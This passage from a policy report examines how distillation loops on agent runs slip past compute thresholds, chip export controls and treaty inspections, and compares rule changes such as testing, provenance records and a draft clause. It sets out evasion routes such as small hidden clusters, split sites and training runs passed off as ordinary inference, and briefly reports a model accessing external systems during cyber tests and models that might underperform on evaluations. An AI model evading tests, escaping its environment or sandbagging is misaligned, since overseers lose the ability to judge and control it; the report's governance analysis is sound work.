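They still consider the research limits necessary, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a 16-chip cluster could do after two years what now takes 144 chips. They are especially concerned about innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning, such as a distillation loop whose gains compounded, because these might come with little warning. They believe the treaty would work if governments adopted it now,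 but they repeat in the conference proceedings version (Scher and colleagues, 2026) that new ways of developing AI could weaken it. Ruiloba Portilla also concludes that the loop remains a challenge to the draft's thresholds.

### The loop on 16 chips

The draft treaty requires any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a banned pre-training run is impractical on unmonitored chips.

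A loop is much faster because someone else has already done the pre-training. At the same rate, 16 H100s would take 112 days to generate the runs for the search-heavy loop and 5 days to do the update, just under four months in total. The small loop would take less than two and a half hours.

These times are probably too short. The draft's rate assumes that the chips use fast 8-bit arithmetic and reach half their peak speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. If the chips ran seven times slower during generation, as in one of the earlier examples, generation would take more than two years. The limit on unmonitored chips would then seriously hinder the search-heavy loop, but not the small one.

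Several sites could share the work, because each attempt at a task is independent of the others. Ten sites with 16 chips each would finish generating the attempts in 11 days at the draft's rate. They would not need a fast connection, since the 30 billion tokens that the developer keeps would fit on a portable drive. The draft treats chips as one cluster if their owners have networked them "to perform workloads together", but it's unclear whether sites that only exchange files would count.

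Larger hidden clusters would finish far sooner. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard they would be to find.

| H100-equivalents | Time for the search-heavy loop | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.5 hours | Probably relatively easy |
| 1,000 | 2 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 19 days | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 117 days | Probably challenging |

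Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar conclusion after comparing eight proposals. They divide enforcement into controlling monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones, and expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to need less compute. Satellites can reliably find facilities of about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. Sales records and other sources help, but hundreds of thousands to millions of advanced AI chips have no known owner. The study excludes consumer graphics chips, so it may understate the problem for small loops.

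### What inspectors can learn from chips that run inference

A developer may not need to hide that it is generating trajectories. Chips in a declared facility may run existing models if inspectors can verify that the chips are not being used for banned training. One way is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference, so slow connections would let a developer run a model but not train one.

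Chips designed to be useful only for inference would have a similar effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates their feasibility as medium and estimates that they are one to four years away. Companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but owners could probably adapt some of them for training without much effort.

Neither measure would hinder generating agent runs, because generation is inference. A facility with slow cables could still do 96 per cent of the computation in the search-heavy loop. The developer could then copy the successful runs to 16 unmonitored H100s and finish the update in about five days. If generation doesn't count as training, the compute limits would allow this.

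Inspectors might recognise the loop by its pattern of use. An agent that makes 64 attempts at each of 300,000 tasks, while a program scores and saves the results, behaves differently from a chat service. But a company testing a model on benchmarks, or a customer paying for repeated attempts at hard problems, may produce much the same pattern. Measurements of power and heat would not reveal the purpose of the work.

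The draft also allows inspectors to repeat some of the work an operator has declared. This can confirm that a particular model produced a particular output, but it can't show what the operator will do with it. To learn that, inspectors would have to read the stored records, which may contain private or secret information, or follow the files to wherever the training takes place.

Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard inference would be to monitor. They expect that verifying that nobody is creating a new AI would be much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Distillation makes this distinction less useful, because running the existing model is part of creating the new one.

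If inspectors can't tell whether chips are doing banned work, the draft requires the operator to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this last resort when they conclude that monitored facilities can be controlled. In a distillation loop, if generation counted as training and looked the same as ordinary use, a strict inspector would have to shut down services that the treaty is meant to preserve. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether enforcement is technically possible, not the harm such shutdowns would do.

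### A treaty that relies on audits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists other treaty proposals, with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed the lowest. The update in the search-heavy loop would exceed it even without counting generation, but the small loop would still be far below it. The post presenting their proposal, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, invites others to describe the compute limits in more detail.

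Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty without an automatic ban. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of the models, their security and the company's risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. If the audits continued after each round of training, an auditor could discover that a loop had made a model more dangerous, however little compute the loop used.

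MIRI's draft also provides for testing models, but only those from declared training runs. A developer doesn't have to declare a run below 10²² FLOP, so the Technical Body might never test a model that improved through a series of small updates. The audit-based treaty has a similar gap for models that start below its threshold. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether such thresholds should include post-training and inference.

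Audits also depend on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt can significantly alter a model's results, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe.

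## When the agent runs come from another developer's model

Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors could at least visit the chips that generate the runs. In the outside-teacher loop, those chips belong to another company and may be in another country. In the largest known case, Chinese developers train models on output from American models while US export controls limit the chips they can buy.

### Why chip controls test the claim

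Export controls limit compute without setting a compute threshold. They restrict which AI chips a country can buy, and so how much computation its developers can do. Nobody has to count the FLOP in a training run or decide whether generating data is part of training. The controls' effect depends instead on whose chips do the computation.

Suppose a Chinese developer has a US company's model fix several thousand bugs and saves the records. The US company has already trained this model, the teacher, and runs it on chips it owns or rents. The Chinese developer needs chips only to pre-train its own base model and to update it on the records. (EU guidelines similarly leave the teacher's pre-training out of the student's compute total.) If the update passes on much of the teacher's ability, a limit on Chinese chips misses most of the compute behind that ability, but the limit still works if the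 result depends mainly on the base model.

US controls still apply mainly to hardware. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month the Commerce Department also introduced a rule to try to stop Chinese companies from using better chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the US, as Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports.

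The department briefly tried to control access to models instead. In June, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models to comply with a government directive, then restored it on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* that the restriction covered all foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own staff.

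### The volumes that US companies allege

The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
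| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive material |

MiniMax made almost four-fifths of the requests, so at least that share was for agentic coding and tool use. Some of Moonshot's requests were too, but Anthropic does not say how many.

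A single trajectory can contain many exchanges. If an agent takes 30 turns to finish a task and each turn is one exchange, 13 million exchanges amount to about 430,000 runs, which is still more than ten times as many attempts as in the small loop.

Later accusations involved larger numbers. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to actors linked to Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the figure to more than 151 million between May and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The periods overlap, so the two figures can't be added. The daily average is about two and a half times as high in the later period, either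 because the activity grew or because Anthropic recognised more of it.

Anthropic also alleged in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had Claude answer live questions from their customers and used the responses as training data. If so, the same computation answered a customer's question and produced a training example. A rule that counts generation only when a developer runs it for training would be hard to apply here.

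OpenAI has made similar claims about Chinese companies, and Google has described such activity without identifying who was behind it, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In June OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation, the Atlantic Council reports.

### What Chinese documents describe

Chinese researchers have also written openly about using US models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times, November). Companies were building software to automate the process and hiring specialists to prepare the data.

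In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a sixth of the compute needed for the update in the small loop. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

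In a February 2026 paper closer to the agent loops discussed here, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to coordinate such work, which is part of what a scaffold does.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is that a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can then train many models on it. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but they can't confirm Anthropic's figures because they describe the methods of particular projects, not the total traffic to US models.

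### Statements by the US government

The Straits Times reports that US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. On 21 July Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of US models in many Chinese ones. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot a day later of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable. On 23 July Bessent wrote that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft.

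In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy and states that they extracted billions of tokens, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. A total of the student model's own training FLOP would also leave out the compute used to generate that data.

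The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen ended without an announced agreement on distillation. After Presidents Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI in general, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It did not mention AI chips, although it had threatened countermeasures that week over the new chip rule. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

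### China's reply and ordinary distillation

In Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has also publicly rejected the accusations and promised countermeasures if the US uses the accusations to "contain" Chinese developers. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models.

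The officials are right that distillation is standard. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to give customers something faster and cheaper, which is uncontroversial because Google owns both. Toner (2026) gives this example in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* and adds that academics routinely distil commercial models for research. Elon Musk told a US court that "generally all the AI companies" do it. US companies also use Chinese models this way. Thinking Machines reportedly generated early training data for its own model with Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and other models.

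Distillation is legal. The dispute is mostly about contracts, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models. LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that US trade-secret law covers even mass distillation, because a legitimate customer could get the same kind of output.

### What still requires chips

Even the largest alleged campaign would take little computation to train on. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba was one 1,000-token turn of an agent's run, which gives 151 billion tokens. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on all of them once would take

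6 × 40 × 10⁹ × 151 × 10⁹ = 3.6 × 10²² FLOP

At the optimistic rate in MIRI's draft treaty, 16 H100s could finish the training in under four weeks. If the teacher had 400 billion active parameters, generating the tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times as much compute as the training, and would run on chips that the US controls don't restrict.

Pre-training the same student on 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times as much as the update, and the 16 chips would need seven years to do it. Chip controls therefore affect the base model far more than the distillation. But a thousand H100s could do the pre-training in about six weeks at the same rate, and Chinese companies have many more chips than that. Heim estimates in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that a single failure of the controls let Huawei obtain chips with the computing power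 of about a million H100s.

Heim argues that the controls are better at constraining a whole industry than at preventing one training run. A company with fewer chips can still train a flagship model, but it can't serve as many customers. On this view, the controls can be useful even if Chinese models match American ones on benchmarks.

Anthropic argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit distillation too. This argument is stronger for training than for extraction, because the US company's chips generate the answers being extracted. It is strongest for reinforcement learning, in which the student model must generate its own attempts. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to grade answers for this kind of training, but it still had to generate the answers it learned from.

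### How much capability came from US models

The US companies can see the requests, the accounts that sent them and the patterns they form, which together are reasonable evidence that someone was collecting training data. Anthropic also matched the timing of MiniMax's requests to MiniMax's public product plans, and says that nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If that account is right, MiniMax got a better teacher model without any further work, which a model learning from its own runs can't rely on.

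The companies can't see the training. To measure how much the output helped, someone would have to train the same base model with and without it, as in the experiments described earlier. An outsider could try this with an open-weight base model but would have to guess which responses the Chinese developer kept. A watermark would show only that the training data included output from US models, which might have come from the internet.

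The volume of exchanges is also a poor measure of the gain. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, a fivefold increase in teacher data hardly helped the student model. Extra data on unfamiliar tasks may be worth more, but the accusers do not say how varied the requests were.

Distillers may lack some of the most useful information too. LawAI sees no evidence that they obtain full hidden reasoning or the teacher's token probabilities, which on-policy distillation needs. Missing reasoning may also explain why the student in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment learned less from Claude than from a weaker model. Anthropic and the US agencies describe attempts to extract or reconstruct reasoning, but a reconstruction may differ from the original.

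Estimates of distillation's importance differ widely. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the primary factor, and that public information did not show how significant it was. The Alibaba figures, which came out after she spoke, strengthen the case that distillation is widespread, but not that it explains most of the Chinese models' progress.

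The lag behind the best US models is consistent with either view. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. A UK government assessment cited in IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* puts the lag of leading Chinese open-weight models at about eight months, "likely assisted by distillation". According to the same assessment, frontier capabilities double every four months, so models eight months behind would have about a quarter of the frontier's capability on that measure.

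A developer who relies on a teacher model should lag behind it, since the teacher has to exist first. But a developer who copies published methods or has fewer chips should lag too. Benchmarks may also understate the lag, given Epoch AI's warning about distilled models.

*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes conflicting results on whether distillation or reinforcement learning does more for a model's reasoning. There is more agreement that distillation can't replace the rest of training. Toner says it can speed up or skip some stages but can't reproduce a whole model, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says the student model's abilities depend partly on the compute available to train it.

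Chip controls therefore miss the computation that produces the runs, and they barely affect the training done on them. They still restrict the pre-training and reinforcement learning that make a student model capable of learning from those runs. The public evidence supports a real gain from training on US models' output, particularly in coding and tool use, but doesn't show how many months Chinese models would lag without it.

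### Making the output harder to learn from

US companies can try to protect their models directly. The September advisory recommends that they limit the depth of reasoning shown to suspected distillers, vary the style of responses, or switch those users to a weaker model without telling them. Anthropic already has its models summarise their reasoning, which makes it less useful as training data. Toner expects many such defences to flag legitimate use by mistake.

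RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives behind distillation, whether by raising its cost or by reducing the quality of the resulting models, and that broader policy tools might be needed. The former Alibaba engineer's point about reuse helps explain why a higher price might not deter a developer, who can spread the cost of one answer over every model trained on it. Detection also has limits. Fedasiuk notes that any customer can turn a model's output into training data, so he thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable and wants the US to sanction industrial-scale fraud instead.

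## Ways to write a rule that catches the loop

Sanctions and hidden reasoning protect the company that owns the teacher model, but they don't help a regulator learn how capable the student has become. Several changes to the law might do that. The comparison below assumes that a developer runs one of the three worked loops on a model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as in the earlier examples. On that assumption, the starting models took 2.8 to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well below the EU limit of 10²⁵.

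### Counting the runs, including the failures

Counting generation compute would change little in the EU, which already counts it for private runs, but it would settle whether that compute counts in California, where the law leaves the question open. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer who repeated the search-heavy loop would cross the limit in the 41st round if generation counted and in the 896th if it didn't. The small loop would take more than 50,000 rounds either way.

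Drafters also have to decide whether to count whole experiments that the developer abandons. Suppose a developer tries the search-heavy loop with ten different scaffolds and releases only the best of the ten models. The work takes 10 × 1.6 × 10²³ = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a tenth of that went into the released model. Erben and colleagues would leave out the other nine branches because they think such experiments add more to general knowledge than to any one model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects that this lets developers hide a large part of their work. The objection is strong for a loop, since picking the best of ten models filters results much as picking the best of ten runs does.

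Complying takes little work for ordinary fine-tuning, since the developer keeps a count of tokens. Checking the count is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary scheme set up no independent technical way to verify reported compute or to detect the use of distillation to stay under a threshold.

### Adding the teacher's compute

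A rule could add up compute over a model's whole lineage, including the training of its teachers. If the teacher in the outside-teacher loop took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the student's total would exceed that figure as soon as it trained on one of the teacher's examples. The rule would add nothing to the totals for the small and search-heavy loops, because in those the model is its own teacher and its pre-training is already counted.

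A rule that adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total ignores how much the student learned. A small model that sorts a shop's emails, trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model, would be assigned the same 10²⁶ FLOP as a student that learned far more. Erben and colleagues add that there is no reliable way to convert a student's improvement into FLOP, even if someone proved that the teacher's data caused it. They count at most the teacher's inference compute when the teacher stays fixed, and they count its training compute only when the two models train each other.

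They would treat models assembled from existing ones differently, counting only the largest component's compute rather than the sum. A combination of ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would therefore count as 10²⁵ FLOP. They concede that developers could exploit this by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. Applying the same rule to teachers would stop the total from growing with each extra teacher, but the email sorter would still inherit 10²⁶ FLOP.

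*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* supports counting teacher models' compute but would exclude open resources. If open resources include open-weight models, a loop with an outside teacher would count in full when the teacher is closed and hardly at all when it is open, though the student might learn just as much from either. The closed teacher's compute is also the figure the student's developer is least likely to know.

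### A lower limit for models that use much inference

Ord suggests keeping a high threshold for most models and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. All three starting models exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, so the lower threshold could catch every loop in its first round without measuring the loop.

A developer who trains the bug-fixing model to work in one attempt, without tools, makes it less dependent on inference and could argue that the lower limit no longer applies. The rule would therefore have to cover models trained on the outputs of heavy inference as well as models trained to use heavy inference.

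It would also cover many models. Developers now routinely train general-purpose models to reason at length, so the extra condition excludes few recent ones, and 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A company that adapts one of them to its own paperwork could fall under rules meant for frontier models. Ord himself objects that the scheme is more complicated and gives fewer bright lines. He likes adding deployment inference to the total even less, because the law would then regulate how people use a model instead of the model itself.

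### Treating a changed model as a new one

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring behaviour instead of compute. Their paper, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, is a companion to the study by Erben and colleagues. In their scheme a scaffold doesn't modify a model, but distillation can, so the bug-fixing model might count as new as soon as its developer trains it.

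Their preferred method rates the original and the modified model in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

They choose a sum because successive changes in the same direction then add up exactly. This suits a loop, provided the law sets the right starting point. In the earlier example, the bug-fixing model's score without its scaffold rose from 20 to 41, 51.5 and 56.8 per cent over three rounds. If a 25-point change counted as a new model, no round would qualify when compared with the previous one, but the second would when compared with the original. Each round should therefore be compared with the last version that a regulator assessed.

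A broad profile can miss a narrow gain, as Pacchiardi and colleagues intend. But most of the distillation experiments found narrow gains. A loop that made a model much better at breaking into computer systems, and at nothing else, might barely change the total.

Their other method compares the two models' answers question by question. It measures how much more often they agree than chance would predict:

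similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the original model answers 60 per cent of four-option questions correctly and the modified model 70 per cent. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 42 per cent and would pick the same wrong answer on another 4 per cent, so the expected agreement is 46 per cent. If they agree on 82 per cent, the similarity is 0.67. The measure can reveal a narrow change if the questions cover it, but low similarity doesn't show that the model has improved, because new mistakes lower it too.

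Anyone with both sets of weights could run these tests, which the study calls "moderately burdensome". The study leaves the threshold to policymakers and suggests experiments to find out whether easier measures, such as the amount of data or compute, predict the change in behaviour. Until someone runs those experiments, ordinary fine-tuners would have to run the tests to learn that they have no duties.

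### Testing after each round

A regulator might care more about whether a model can now do something dangerous than about how much it has changed. Testing the model after every round would show this for all three loops. Running 500 tasks, with one unaided attempt and four scaffolded attempts at each, takes 75 million tokens if each attempt takes 30,000. That is under 4 per cent of the compute in the small loop. Building reliable tests and interpreting the results takes much more effort than running them.

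Scores alone are a risky trigger. A developer could make the model underperform, and Erben and colleagues warn that the version tested may differ from the version released. Testing with a strong public scaffold solves neither problem, but it makes a model less likely to fail only because the tester prompted it badly.

A rule's timing also matters, because most models in a loop are never released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its systemic-risk assessment to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases. Ord worries that a laboratory could go through many rounds of the loop without outsiders knowing, and wants companies to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans.

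In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on capability (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such rules must still specify who has to test, because a testing duty on everyone who fine-tunes a model would be enormous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Distilled models that trail by six to eight months would qualify regardless of how much compute they used. A scaffolded model could qualify even before anyone distilled it, because the definition includes systems. However, the paper warns that small start-ups unable to undergo even a light audit might not launch their products.

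It would be easier, Erben and colleagues suggest, to look for models that score unusually well for their reported compute and then investigate them. A good distilled student would stand out, but so would a model trained on unusually good data. This approach would miss any model that its developer never released.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a law that would mainly regulate developers rather than models. The rules would cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or on compute passed some amount. They argue that capability increasingly comes from scaffolds and inference as well as from the trained model, and that a statute tied to a property of models soon goes out of date. Financial regulation already focuses on companies because banks and insurers change their products quickly.

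For a covered company, arguments about how to count compute would largely disappear. The company could not avoid its duties by splitting a loop into rounds, saving the runs before training on them, or leaving the scaffold in place. The necessary records are mostly financial accounts, which large companies already keep. The law would need to treat a company and its subsidiaries as one, and Ball's draft federal statute includes a definition of affiliates that could do this.

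But at the price of compute that Heim and Koessler assume, the small loop costs under $100 and the search-heavy loop about $110,000. A newcomer who starts from an open model could run either one many times without approaching a limit meant for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

This gap is more serious if newcomers can get close to the frontier. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which diminishing returns shrink the advantage of very large models until developers with little capital have similar capabilities. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects more companies to reach the frontier, by more varied routes, if progress comes less from pre-training. Both are predictions, and the distillation experiments only partly support them, since most student models improved on tasks close to their training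 data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based rules to address new risks from the most advanced systems, which five to ten US firms produce. They don't want these rules to replace all others. Their approach works well for abilities that appear first at those firms, but it is weaker once a newcomer can copy those abilities into an open model.

### Records of where the runs came from

A law could require developers to record which model produced the agent runs they train on, which scaffold it used, how many attempts it made and how the filter chose among them. This would reveal all three loops without restricting any of them, and would give regulators figures that the training file doesn't contain.

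Keeping every failed run would be a nuisance, since the search-heavy loop would produce nearly 8 terabytes of text at about four bytes a token. A 200-byte summary of each of its 19.2 million attempts would take under 4 gigabytes, and the small loop's summaries would take 8 megabytes. Keeping such summaries would be almost no burden for an ordinary fine-tuner whose software writes the log automatically.

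The weak point is that developers have to be honest. A developer who secretly collects another company's output will not write down its source, although that company may have logs of the requests. Cloud companies could keep records too, but Ansari notes that identifying customers is much harder for inference, which arrives as many small automated requests, than for a few long training jobs. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report that a log is false.

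### A safety case before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A law could require a developer to produce one at set points during a reinforcement-learning run before continuing.

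Companies can stop at such points. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests, so a safety case written only for deployment would have come too late. For a loop, the developer would have to argue that the agent can't escape its test environment while generating runs, that the verifier doesn't reward cheating, and that the next round is unlikely to produce an ability the developer can't control.

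A rule limited to reinforcement learning would miss all three example loops, because they use supervised fine-tuning on saved runs. The two methods can push the weights in the same direction, so the rule should cover any training on outputs selected by a verifier. It would then need a high minimum size, or someone who spent less than $100 on training would have to write a long argument.

### The repairs compared

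The table assumes a newcomer who runs each loop once.

| Repair | Who holds the records | Cost to ordinary fine-tuning | Small loop | Search-heavy loop | Outside-teacher loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count generation | Developer, cloud company | Low | Missed | Missed, unless near the limit | Missed |
| Add teachers' compute | Teacher's developer | High if a frontier model supplied any data | Missed | Missed | Caught if the teacher exceeds the limit |
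| Lower limit for inference-heavy models | Developer | High for large reasoning models | Caught, if worded broadly | Caught, if worded broadly | Caught, if worded broadly |
| New model if behaviour changes | Anyone with both versions | Moderate | Depends on the change | Depends on the change | Depends on the change |
| Test after each round | Developer or outside tester | Moderate to high | Caught if the ability is dangerous | Caught if the ability is dangerous | Caught if the ability is dangerous |
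| Regulate the company | Company accountants | None for small firms | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Record where runs came from | Developer, teacher's owner | Low | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed, if the developer is honest |
| Safety case for reinforcement learning | Developer | None, unless it covers fine-tuning | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Changing how compute is counted is the least effective way to catch loops that use little compute. Requiring records and tests works better, because a regulator can use the records to establish that a loop took place and the tests to judge whether it mattered.

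### The case for leaving thresholds alone

A compute threshold can be useful without catching every capable model. Erben and colleagues want it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. They would raise the EU figure to 10²⁶ FLOP, because 10²⁵ brings in older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would also review the figure twice a year. When critics point out that small models often beat larger ones, Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can still designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

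Large base models also remain necessary, even though distillation can add a skill with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent more compute. But small models seem to lack the larger ones' ability to reason across many fields. That breadth still comes mostly from pre-training, which does count towards a compute threshold.

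A high compute threshold also keeps the cost of regulation low. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance would cost only a small fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model, and that the threshold should rise over time so that it affects few systems. Any change that makes the rule cover small distillation loops gives up some of this advantage.

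The best argument for the filter is that most students in the experiments caught up with larger models but did not surpass them. A regulator who examines the largest models should therefore see most dangerous abilities there first, and have some months to prepare before smaller models acquire them.

However, preparation doesn't restrain the developer of the cheaper model. Designation might, but only if the Commission knows about the model. Caputo thinks regulators have implicitly relied on having only a few leading companies to watch. If a newcomer's loop produces the model, the defence of the threshold depends on someone using records and tests to check models that fall below it.

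### A draft clause

A clause that keeps the existing threshold and adds a check below it might read:

> Anyone who trains a general-purpose model on more than 100 million tokens of successful agent runs must test it before release, with and without a public scaffold, for the dangerous abilities on the regulator's list. This applies if the model, or the model it was built from, took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Runs count at full length and add up across rounds and companies until someone tests the model. If a score reaches the regulator's published danger level, the developer must notify the regulator and wait 30 days. The developer must record which model produced the runs, how many attempts it made and how the developer chose which to keep.

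All three loops fall under the clause in their first round. The small and outside-teacher loops train on 300 million tokens and the search-heavy loop on 30 billion. Counting full runs matters because a developer who wants a model to work without tools may keep only 2,000 tokens from each 30,000-token run, which would reduce the small loop's count to 20 million. A developer can't avoid the clause by restarting from the original weights, since the earlier runs still count. The danger level is fixed, so a model doesn't become exempt just because frontier models have improved.

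Some effective training would still escape the rule. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned their student model on about 10,000 runs of at most 4,096 tokens each, or at most about 41 million tokens. The student has 7 billion parameters, so even pre-training it on 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken less than 10²⁴ FLOP. A toolbox that leaves the weights unchanged would also escape the rule.

Suppose a public library service fine-tunes an open 32-billion-parameter model to repair old web pages so that blind visitors can use them. It trains on 10,000 successful runs of 30,000 tokens each. The computing time costs less than $100, but under the rule the library must also set up tests for abilities such as hacking, which could take an engineer a week. If learning to edit web code also made the model better at finding security flaws, the library might have to wait 30 days to release it.

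An exemption for harmless purposes would be easy to abuse, because the released weights can be used for other purposes. The regulator could instead run the tests free of charge. The rule's numbers should also be easy to change. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how a legislature can set the basic definition and let an agency update a more technical one.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado describes a conflict between burdening benign models and missing risky ones. Changing the numbers can't remove that conflict. Raising the minimum to a billion tokens would exempt the library, but it would also exempt the small loop, because the two are the same size.
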